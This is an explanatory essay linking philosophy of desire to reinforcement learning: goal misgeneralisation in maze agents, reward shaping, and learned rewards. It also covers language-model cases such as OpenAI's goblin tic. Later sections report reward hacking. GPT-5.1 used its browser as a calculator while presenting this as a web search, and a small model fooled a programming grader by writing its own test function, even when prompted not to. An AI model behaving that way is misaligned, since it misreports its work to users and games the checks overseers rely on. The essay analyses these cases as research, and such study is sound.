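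Addiction is also awkward for Schroeder's theory, which implies that if a drug inflates the learning signal, addicts should want it for itself more than almost anything. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, who developed the theory further in 2014, deny this because people tend to excuse addicts to some extent. They compare a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. Most people would think the second parent worse. Arpaly and Schroeder attribute the first parent's behaviour to habit and exaggerated expectations, and conclude that the desire for cocaine is weaker than it looks. *In Praise of Desire*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions this conclusion because a craving that takes up more and more attention seems to be what a very strong desire is like.

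### Ainslie on money and solitaire

Since value learned through association should fade once the original reward stops, Ainslie (2013) looks for another source of lasting desire. He thinks people can also reward themselves through imagination and emotion, but they use up this reward too quickly. Someone who replays a triumph in their head whenever they like soon gets bored with it.

Ainslie traces this to impatience. In experiments, people and animals value a delayed reward at roughly A/(1 + kd), where A is its size, d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 1 per day, a reward of 8 tomorrow is worth 4 today, so a person would rather have 5 now. Ten days earlier, the 8 was worth about 0.67 and the 5 about 0.45, so the same person would have preferred to wait for the 8. In a daydream, nothing stops people from skipping to the good part, so they keep taking the smaller reward before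 their appetite has built up.

Events outside a person's control solve this problem if they are rare enough. Winning at solitaire brings no prize and predicts nothing, yet the turn of a card can be exciting. If the player cheated, the game would soon stop mattering. In his reply to Lea and Webley, Ainslie treats money the same way, as one example of value that is not a means to something else. Getting money is a good occasion for emotion because it is hard to do and because money's usefulness sets it apart from equally hard but arbitrary goals. Sporting victories, success in love and finds for a collection are good occasions too. Several of Ainslie's acquaintances admitted being tempted to drive farther for cheap petrol than the savings justified, because they enjoyed the feeling of winning.

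This explains why a regular salary can stop being exciting even though it buys as much as ever. It would also explain why collectors want a rare stamp rather than a perfect copy. But Ainslie admits that his account is much less precise than the models of learning from outside rewards. The appetite it depends on also seems hard to measure. Most rare things interest nobody, so past rewards may still determine which ones a person starts to care about. Rarity may then help sustain the interest.

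Ainslie does not regard such interests as malfunctions, but he sees no sharp line between playing an instrument, a bad habit and an addiction. Activities at the addictive end strongly attract people who want to avoid them.

### Where "misfiring" fits

The word "fault" fits best when something triggers a response that evolved for something else. Lea and Webley give examples from early research on instinct, in which male grayling butterflies pursued cardboard discs as if they were females and a greylag goose tried to brood an Easter egg. Saccharin is another example, and heroin acts on receptors that did not evolve to respond to it. If some brains register a fully expected dose of nicotine as better than expected, their learning is also faulty.

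It is less fair to call learning faulty when its result was reasonable and the world then changed. Homer's watering mouth reflected an estimate that had once been right, as did the lever-pressing of the rats that worked for a food signal after the food had made them ill. The system that produced these outdated estimates can correct them after a few more encounters.

A taste that has become an end in itself may not even be out of date. People who enjoy decaffeinated coffee for its flavour are not expecting caffeine, so its absence does not show that they are mistaken. A possible objection draws on *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy website, which argues that pleasure represents how much something helps an animal to survive and reproduce. On that view, a collector's enjoyment of a used stamp would be something like an optical illusion. But the collector would have little reason to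 want to be rid of it, because an illusion about survival value need not make anyone's life worse.

Evidence that a desire is harmful does not show that the learning behind it was faulty. The diagnosis of hoarding disorder, for example, depends on distress and unusable rooms, not on how the desire for the objects arose. Similarly, a gambler who has lost the rent money has been harmed even if every step of the learning was normal. To show that the learning was faulty, researchers would need something like Jaffe's comparison of nicotine with food. They would have to find that gamblers' losses lower the value of the game much less than equally large disappointments lower the value of other things.

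## Game-playing agents that collect keys and shields they do not need

In two experiments published in 2022, game-playing programs kept collecting objects that had never earned them reward, even in games where the objects were no longer useful. The researchers knew the objects had never earned reward because they had chosen the reward themselves, whereas nobody has a full record of what has rewarded a stamp collector or a gambler.

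The programs, which researchers call agents, were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. In both experiments the learning ended before the test began, so the agents could not change however badly they did. A rat that works for a light, by contrast, keeps learning during the test, and its interest eventually fades.

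### Surplus keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a maze game from the picture on the screen. The maze contained keys, which the agent picked up on contact, and chests, which opened on contact if the agent had a key. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys.

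The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Because keys were scarce, an agent would do well by collecting every key it could find and opening chests along the way. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game, leaving chests unopened.

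This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agent still navigated the mazes and opened chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been an easier goal to learn than opening chests because the agent succeeded at it more often. An agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, and in training collecting keys and opening chests occurred together.

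The agent may also have stored a value for keys that was accurate in the training mazes, where another key nearly always let it open another chest. In a test maze with three chests, a fourth key is useless, but an agent relying on the stored value would still collect it. This would make the agent much like the rats that worked for a food signal after the food had made them ill.

Another of the group's experiments makes this explanation less certain. Their agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and training used the estimates to improve the choices. In the game CoinRun, the agent had to reach a coin, which during training was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept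 moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, going past the place where its estimates were highest.

So an agent's actions do not always follow its stored values, even when those values helped to train them. The key-collecting agent may have overestimated the value of keys, or it may just have had a habit of going to them. Langosco and colleagues did not run a new-response test, which would have shown whether the agent would learn a new action that produced only another key.

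### Shields with no monsters left

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which an agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for eating an apple and lost 1 point if a monster caught it. If it was carrying a shield, it lost no point, and the monster and the shield both disappeared. The agent could not rely on outrunning the monsters, because they sometimes moved two squares at once. The best plan was to concentrate on shields while there were monsters, and on apples once the monsters had gone and shields were useless.

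The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterward. It ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. More training on 25-step games would probably not have helped, since the agent had already trained for at least 3 billion steps and its performance had stopped improving.

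Picking up a shield had never earned a point, while apples had earned points even in the short games. The agent therefore had enough information to tell a useful object from a rewarded one. But always putting shields first would have worked well in the short games, so training did little to discourage it. The agent ended up somewhere between always favouring shields and favouring them only when monsters were around.

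The dogs in the old experiment that Kemp and Grace cited never got the chance to learn that the shocks had stopped. The agent could see the whole board and that there were no monsters on it, but it had no training in what to do in that situation.

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning. It earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. But in a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it never recovered. Continued learning can correct an outdated goal if the agent's mistakes don't destroy the rewards it needs to learn from.

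### How much variety is enough

The shield problem disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 100 steps. This agent had experienced boards without monsters in training, and in the test it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. They did not try this with the keys. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top right corner of a maze. Moving the cheese around near the corner did not stop the mouse from relying on the cheese's usual location unless the cheese could appear within quite a large area.

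Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not stop an agent from collecting keys it does not need. Ordinary training aims for a high average score. Suppose that collecting every key lowers the agent's score by 0.3 points in a maze with few chests and has no effect in other mazes. If 2 per cent of the training mazes have few chests, the habit lowers the average score by only 0.006. Training never finds the perfect agent, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the habit can remain. If 10 per cent have few chests, the habit lowers the average by 0.03 and is more likely to disappear.

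Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose fixing this by training the agent on the mazes where it does worst. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's actual score. One program looks for mazes with high regret while the agent learns to reduce it. In the example, the program would choose mazes with few chests, where the habit lowers the score by the full 0.3. They prove that if the agent brings its worst-case regret to within a small amount of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of the available mazes will be within that same amount of the best possible. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the revealing mazes are rare.

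They tested both kinds of training on a version of the keys game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes were like the test mazes. In a simpler game, with cheese that was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

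The regret methods generally needed fewer revealing mazes, but one of them did worse than ordinary training on the keys game because it underestimated the best possible scores. For each maze, it used the highest score the agent had ever reached there, but with only three chests to find, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck. As a result, the method overlooked the mazes it was supposed to find. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible scores exactly, the same method succeeded in all three games the researchers tried, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing.

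However, this remedy requires creating the situations that reveal the problem and rewarding the right behaviour in them. A designer who builds a maze with surplus keys can do both, but this is much harder for situations that nobody has thought of.

### A useless key and a language model

An agent can be drawn to keys without having been rewarded for opening chests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on text mazes. The model had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time. The instructions explained what a key and a door were.

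When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The 75 per cent applies only to the model's wrong moves, which were about 3 in every 100. Some of these would have gone towards the key by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible directions usually bring an agent closer to any given square.

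In another test, the maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in about 67 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without the key, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

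Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training, such as the connection between keys and progress in games, influenced the model. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and in stories and guides about games a key is almost always worth having. If they are right, the model's tendency to go for the key need not have come from any reward for collecting keys. But the experiment did not compare models with different training, so it cannot show what caused the tendency.

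An earlier example from Shah and colleagues shows that a language model can take a useless step without being rewarded for it. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asked the user for each number before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?" Gopher had not been trained on this task. It had only been given the examples, and in all of them a question came before the answer.

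### Bonuses for useful steps

None of these experiments rewarded the agent for picking up a key or a shield. Designers are often tempted to add such rewards, because an agent that gets no reward until it has found both a key and a chest may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Adding rewards for useful steps, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

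Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent on a short road. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point every time it goes forward and back. If there is no time limit and later points count as much as earlier ones, it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

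The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent loses the progress that earned it. A move back then lowers the agent's total reward by 4 instead of 1, and going forward and back lowers it by 2 overall, the same as without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which can represent how promising the situation seems. When the agent moves from one situation to the next, it receives the bonus

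γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that whatever potentials the designer chooses, this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

To see why, call the situations that the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The bonus for its first move is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The bonus for its second is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but it comes a step later, so it counts for γ times as much, or γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Adding the two cancels γΦ(s₁). The third bonus cancels γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and after T moves all that is left is

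γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the game goes on. The other term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

Suppose holding a key has a potential of 1, every other situation has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent gets 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 when it picks up a key. It gets 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 when it uses the key or puts it down, and 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for each step it keeps holding the key. The table compares this with a plain reward of 0.9 for each pickup.

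| What the agent does | Bonuses from the potential | Their discounted total | Total from the plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a key and opens a chest on the next step, ending the game | +0.9, −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Picks up a key and puts it down, over and over | +0.9, −1, +0.9, −1, … | 0 | About 4.7 |
| Picks up a key and holds it forever | +0.9, −0.1, −0.1, … | 0 | 0.9 |

If opening the chest earns 1, the plain reward lets the agent earn more by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same key. The potential-based bonus doesn't create this incentive, because the agent loses the bonus when it drops the key.

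If a game can end in situations with different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) favours some endings over others. Designers usually avoid this by giving every final situation a potential of 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of potentials affects how quickly the agent learns, even though the bonus does not change the best policy.

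Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary in general. A bonus for moving between situations without this form can make a worse policy look best in some games, so a designer who uses one has to know more about the game. In one of their games, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They used potentials that rose with each flag, which rewarded the agent for collecting flags without giving it a reason to collect them for their own sake.

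### Why learned value is like a loan

The temporal-difference rule already contains this bonus. The prediction error is r + γV(next) − V(now), and the last two terms are Ng and colleagues' bonus with the learned value V in place of the potential. In the example of the light and the lever, reaching the light produced an error of about +0.79, and the missing food then produced one of −0.875. Because the second error came a step later, discounting it by a γ of 0.9 reduced it to about −0.79, which cancelled the first.

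Learned value can therefore strengthen the action that led to a key, but the agent registers an offsetting loss when it leaves that situation, unless actual reward arrives or the new situation is equally promising. This causes no distortion if the estimates are right. An agent that has correctly learned what each key is worth will stop collecting keys when there are no more chests to open.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with each value estimate raised by the potential. He showed that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. They also behave the same under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions. Giving an agent a bonus for holding a key is therefore equivalent to starting it with the belief that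 keys are valuable, which experience can correct if it is wrong.

Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store a separate estimate for each action in each situation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against assuming that it extends to other learning rules or to systems such as neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. The agents that collected keys and shields were neural networks, so the proof is only a rough guide to their behavior.

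Learned value can still distort an agent's choices in two ways. The value may be wrong, for example if the agent learned what keys were worth when chests were plentiful and could no longer learn when chests became scarce. Or a designer, or a program that learns rewards from people, may turn the value into reward, which the agent then receives each time it reaches the situation, with no later deduction.

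### Staying one step from the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a simple example to show how much damage this can do. An agent moves between three states. In the first, it earns nothing, and if it tries to leave, it has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. Leaving takes it to the middle state, where it loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on to the final state. The final state earns it 20 points and sends it back to the first. The middle state is useful only as a means of reaching the final one.

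An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the first state and one step in each of the others. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result.

Now suppose the reward function gives the middle state 1 point instead of −1, perhaps because someone noticed that good things follow it. The other rewards are correct.

| | Moving through all three states | Staying in the middle state |
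|---|---|---|
| Points per step with the mistaken reward | 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21 | 1 |
| True points per step | 19 ÷ 102, or about 0.19 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward goes to the middle state and stays there, which is the worst it could do by the true reward. It still values the final state at 20, but reaching that state means going back to the first state for about 100 steps, when it could have been collecting a point per step in the middle. Any mistaken reward above about 0.2 for the middle state would keep it there.

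The general result concerns a reward function that mixes up reward and value. Marklund and colleagues describe it as

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the share that comes from value. Here value means how much extra reward an agent can expect if it starts from that state and acts in the best way. They prove that for any share above zero, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward will earn −1 per step if the reward in the final state is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough.

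In the example with 20 points and a 1 per cent chance, a small share of value in the reward function is enough to keep the agent in the middle state. That state's value is about 18.6 points higher than the first state's, because it is one step away from the 20 points. A reward function that is 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent value therefore gives the middle state about 0.4 points more than the first.

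Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable to this mistake. States with high reward are hard to visit often, and the agent can often visit states that have high value but whose true reward is well below average. They proved the theorem only for the three-state example and left the question of how widely these conditions matter for future work.

Even if keys earned a reward, Langosco and colleagues' maze would be less vulnerable than the bicycle task, because it has a limited number of keys and the agent can collect each one only once. When the keys run out, the agent has little left to do except open chests. The bicycle could approach the goal any number of times.

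### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

The three-state example starts with a mistaken reward function. Marklund and colleagues also explain how a program could learn such a function from people who know exactly what they want. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumed she liked the taste would keep serving vegetables, when she might have been much happier with a healthier ice cream.

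In a common method, people choose which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour they prefer. A program then finds the rewards that best explain their choices, on the assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider where the clip leaves the agent. If one clip ends far from a key and the other ends right next to it, someone may well choose the second, even though neither agent has achieved anything yet. The program then assigns a reward to being near a key.

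Marklund and colleagues prove that in the simplest case the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant that makes no difference. In this case, each clip shows a single move, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. There must also be enough comparisons, and they must link all the states. In the three-state example, the middle state would then be worth almost as much as the final one, and the agent would stay in the middle state, even if the final state earned only slightly more than 1 point. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

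Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. In the version that Marklund and colleagues describe, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can complete it only once, but it can stay at the top of the ladder for any length of time. The learned reward was high there, and the agent stayed indefinitely.

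Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from people's choices between transcripts of good therapy. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting an urge for about a minute, then gradually for longer. If the learned reward includes credit for each short success, the therapist can keep earning it by never moving on to longer periods, whereas it earns nothing more from a patient who recovers and stops coming. A company would probably notice this and correct it, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

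Asking people a different question might help. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best policy does not change if the learned reward measures how good an action is compared with the best one available. In the notation of the temporal-difference rule, this measure is r + γV(next) − V(now), where V is the true value of each state. It equals the true reward plus Ng and colleagues' bonus, so later steps cancel any credit the agent gets for approaching the goal. A program can learn this quantity only approximately, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on the approximation did poorly in several games.

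## Language models that picked up habits from stray rewards

In late 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began mentioning goblins much more often. The company later traced most of these mentions to a reward it had meant for something else. Another misplaced reward seems to have led a ChatGPT model to use a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had looked something up. Unlike the agents that collected surplus keys, these models were commercial products, and nobody had set out to test them for odd desires.

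### Training a chat model

A chat model starts as a network that learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a grader's scores serve as the reward. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer.

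It is harder for a computer to check whether an answer is playful or helpful than whether a program runs. A second network, called a reward model, often grades such qualities after learning from people's choices between answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models also pick up stray patterns in those choices. For example, people tend to rate longer answers higher, so a chat model can get more reward by writing more, even if the extra words don't help anyone.

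### Goblins from a personality setting

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

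*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs. It notes that frequency alone does not show a tic, since users might have been asking more about fantasy games. When OpenAI later looked at other creatures, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics.

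Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI could see where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which placed instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so on average its responses contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did.

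The prompt explains part of this, since a playful nerd might well mention goblins. But goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training had contributed. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing those words.

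This does not quite show that the reward depended on the words themselves, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The company could check by replacing each goblin with something dull or something equally whimsical and scoring the answer again. Either way, the model would learn to mention goblins, because reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever regularly accompanies what earns the reward.

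### How the goblins spread

OpenAI gave this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. During training, however, mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point. The same network produces every personality, so training one can change the others.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others in two small language models. They trained each version of a model under a different system prompt, on answers that always contained the word "goblin", and then tested it under other prompts. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in about 50 per cent under the others.

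The habit spread less when it was learned under other prompts. The researchers compared a network's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special instructions. The more the two differed before training, the less a habit learned under that prompt tended to spread. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, for example, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This fits OpenAI's observation that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy.

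Earlier training could remove this containment. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under one of three prompts, the average gap between that prompt and the others fell from about 64 points to 5. This was partly because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere, but the second round also increased goblin mentions about equally under all the prompts. Rewarding a habit in one personality may therefore affect all of them once the habit has entered the model's general training.

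References to goblins entered OpenAI's general training because answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It describes a feedback loop in which reward makes the tic more common, the tic appears in the training examples, and those examples make the model even more likely to produce it.

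Copying alone should maintain a habit without making it grow. If 1 per cent of the examples mention goblins, a model that imitates them accurately will mention goblins about 1 per cent of the time. For the habit to grow, something has to favour the goblin answers. Suppose developers unknowingly keep them 1.5 times as often as other answers each time they collect new examples. The share of goblin answers then rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent after one round, 2.2 per cent after two and 7 per cent after five.

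If the developers then stop favouring goblins but keep reusing the model's answers, the share stays at about 7 per cent. Accurate copying does not weaken an unrewarded habit as extinction does. The habit would fade only if the developers filtered it out or added enough text without goblins. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI does not report how much each part of the loop contributed.

### What happened after the reward stopped

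OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This is about what one would expect, since the Nerdy prompt had triggered most of the mentions. Giving Nerdy users ordinary responses would have cut ChatGPT's goblin mentions by about two thirds immediately. The network did not have to unlearn anything for this to happen, so the drop is not evidence of extinction.

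OpenAI also removed the goblin-favouring reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately.

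Much of GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins probably came from renewed training on examples full of goblins, rather than from a desire that had outlived its reward. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the old reward was also used directly to train GPT-5.5. If it was, the reward had not stopped for that model.

The goblins that remained in GPT-5.4 are better evidence of persistence, because they continued in ordinary conversations after Nerdy was removed. But this persistence is of a weak kind, because a chat model's network normally stays fixed between updates, so the model doesn't learn from goblins that earn no reward. Like Allport's banker, who never goes to sea without pay, it has no unrewarded experience that could weaken the habit.

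The case therefore involves both persistence and renewed training, though the evidence for renewed training is stronger. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix. To measure persistence directly, the company could take a model that often mentions goblins and keep training it on new tasks, with no old outputs in the training data and a reward that doesn't depend on whether it mentions goblins. If the mentions declined slowly, that would be something like extinction. If they did not decline at all, the new training might never have affected the habit.

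### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another such habit, "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this to the user as a web search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

The reported cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Searching normally helps a model give a better answer, but a model rewarded for using the tool can earn that reward without finding anything out. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent earned reward in much the same way by riding in circles.

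Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in its study of GPT-5 models. The habit became much less common in later models but did not disappear. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a rate of 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4, or about one response in 2,800. They do not explain the increase. Reused outputs could have passed the habit on, as they did with goblins, or another flawed reward could have encouraged it.

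The researchers also tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator, without looking at its real conversations. They took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last answer, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Their prediction of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses was about 21 times too low. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product. The model seems to have used the browser this way much less often when the conditions were slightly different.

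### Telling a habit from a desire

A collector who wants a particular stamp will try an auction if the local shop does not have it, will give up money or time for it, and will probably still want it after a friend says to forget about it. Someone who says "um" a lot does not look for new ways to say it or give up anything to say it. This suggests three tests for whether a language model wants something or only has a habit: whether it finds new ways to get the thing, whether it gives up something else for it, and whether it keeps pursuing it when its instructions change.

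Persistence under new instructions is the weakest of these tests, because habits can also survive a request to stop. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to solve programming problems, using a grader that the model could fool by writing its own test function. The grader accepted any function that ran without an error. Before training, the model never cheated this way. Afterwards, it cheated in about 50 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and about 54 per cent under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

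The model was clearly doing more than obeying a prompt when it cheated, but it may have merely learned to write a fake test whenever it saw a programming problem. The result would be better evidence of a goal if the researchers had blocked the fake test and the model had found another way to fool the grader.

Instructions do not always fail so completely. In another of the group's experiments, a model trained to accept harmful requests accepted all of them without a system prompt and 26 per cent with one telling it to refuse. The untrained model accepted none, with or without the prompt. An instruction can therefore suppress a trained habit without removing it.

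OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an instruction of this kind in Codex, telling it never to mention goblins, other listed creatures or animals in general unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording. OpenAI published a way to run Codex without the instruction so people could compare the two versions, but did not report how many mentions of goblins the instruction prevented.

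The other tests give little reason to think that the model wanted to talk about goblins. A goblin metaphor adds only a few words, and OpenAI does not describe the model giving up anything to use one. The reward had favoured creature metaphors in general, so the model could have learned to mention raccoons and trolls in the same way as goblins, rather than finding them as new routes to the same goal. The evidence for a desire would be stronger if banning goblins made raccoons more common, or if the model steered conversations about tax towards fantasy novels.

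The Decoder also shows a picture that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki got when he asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn with text characters. It looks much more like a goblin. This could be a new way for the model to produce goblins, but the picture could just as easily be a badly drawn unicorn.

Calculator hacking is a slightly harder case. Opening a browser takes longer than answering directly, but this is a drawback for the model only if training gave it some reason to avoid delay. Pretending to have searched also looks purposeful. The model might have been seeking reward, believing that a grader would give it credit for a search. Or it might have learned to describe every use of the browser as a search because nearly all the examples it had seen were real searches.

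A model that wanted credit for using the web should also open the browser for other things it didn't need to look up, such as the spelling of a common word. OpenAI's description covers only arithmetic. The failed prediction for GPT-5.4 also suggests a habit, because a desire to use the browser should persist after a small change in the setup. This evidence is weak, since the browser may not have worked properly in the test.

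### Testing preferences in language models

Researchers can train a preference into a model on purpose and see what else it affects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained a model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and the model's choices between investments closely matched the target. This preference is more flexible than a verbal tic, because the model has to weigh risk against return in each problem. But the model was not investing its own money, and it may have been following a rule for solving such problems.

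Training can also bring out preferences it did not target. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to name owls as their favourite animal. Models that had first gone through another stage of training, which the researchers call formation, also began to name acacias as their favourite tree. Neither stage had this effect alone. With another pair of traits, training on an interest in quantum physics and computing led models to say their ultimate goal was to conquer the world. Across two models and three such pairs, the untargeted answer appeared 25 to 93 per cent of the time.

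These results are another warning that training a model to do one thing can change other things about it. But a model's statements that its favourite tree is an acacia or that it wants to conquer the world are poor evidence that it has tried to act on those preferences.

There is better evidence that trained-in beliefs can affect what models do. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" more often on unrelated tasks, by about 7 to 16 percentage points in most of the models. Training can therefore influence behaviour well beyond the training examples, although this finding concerns a belief rather than a desire.

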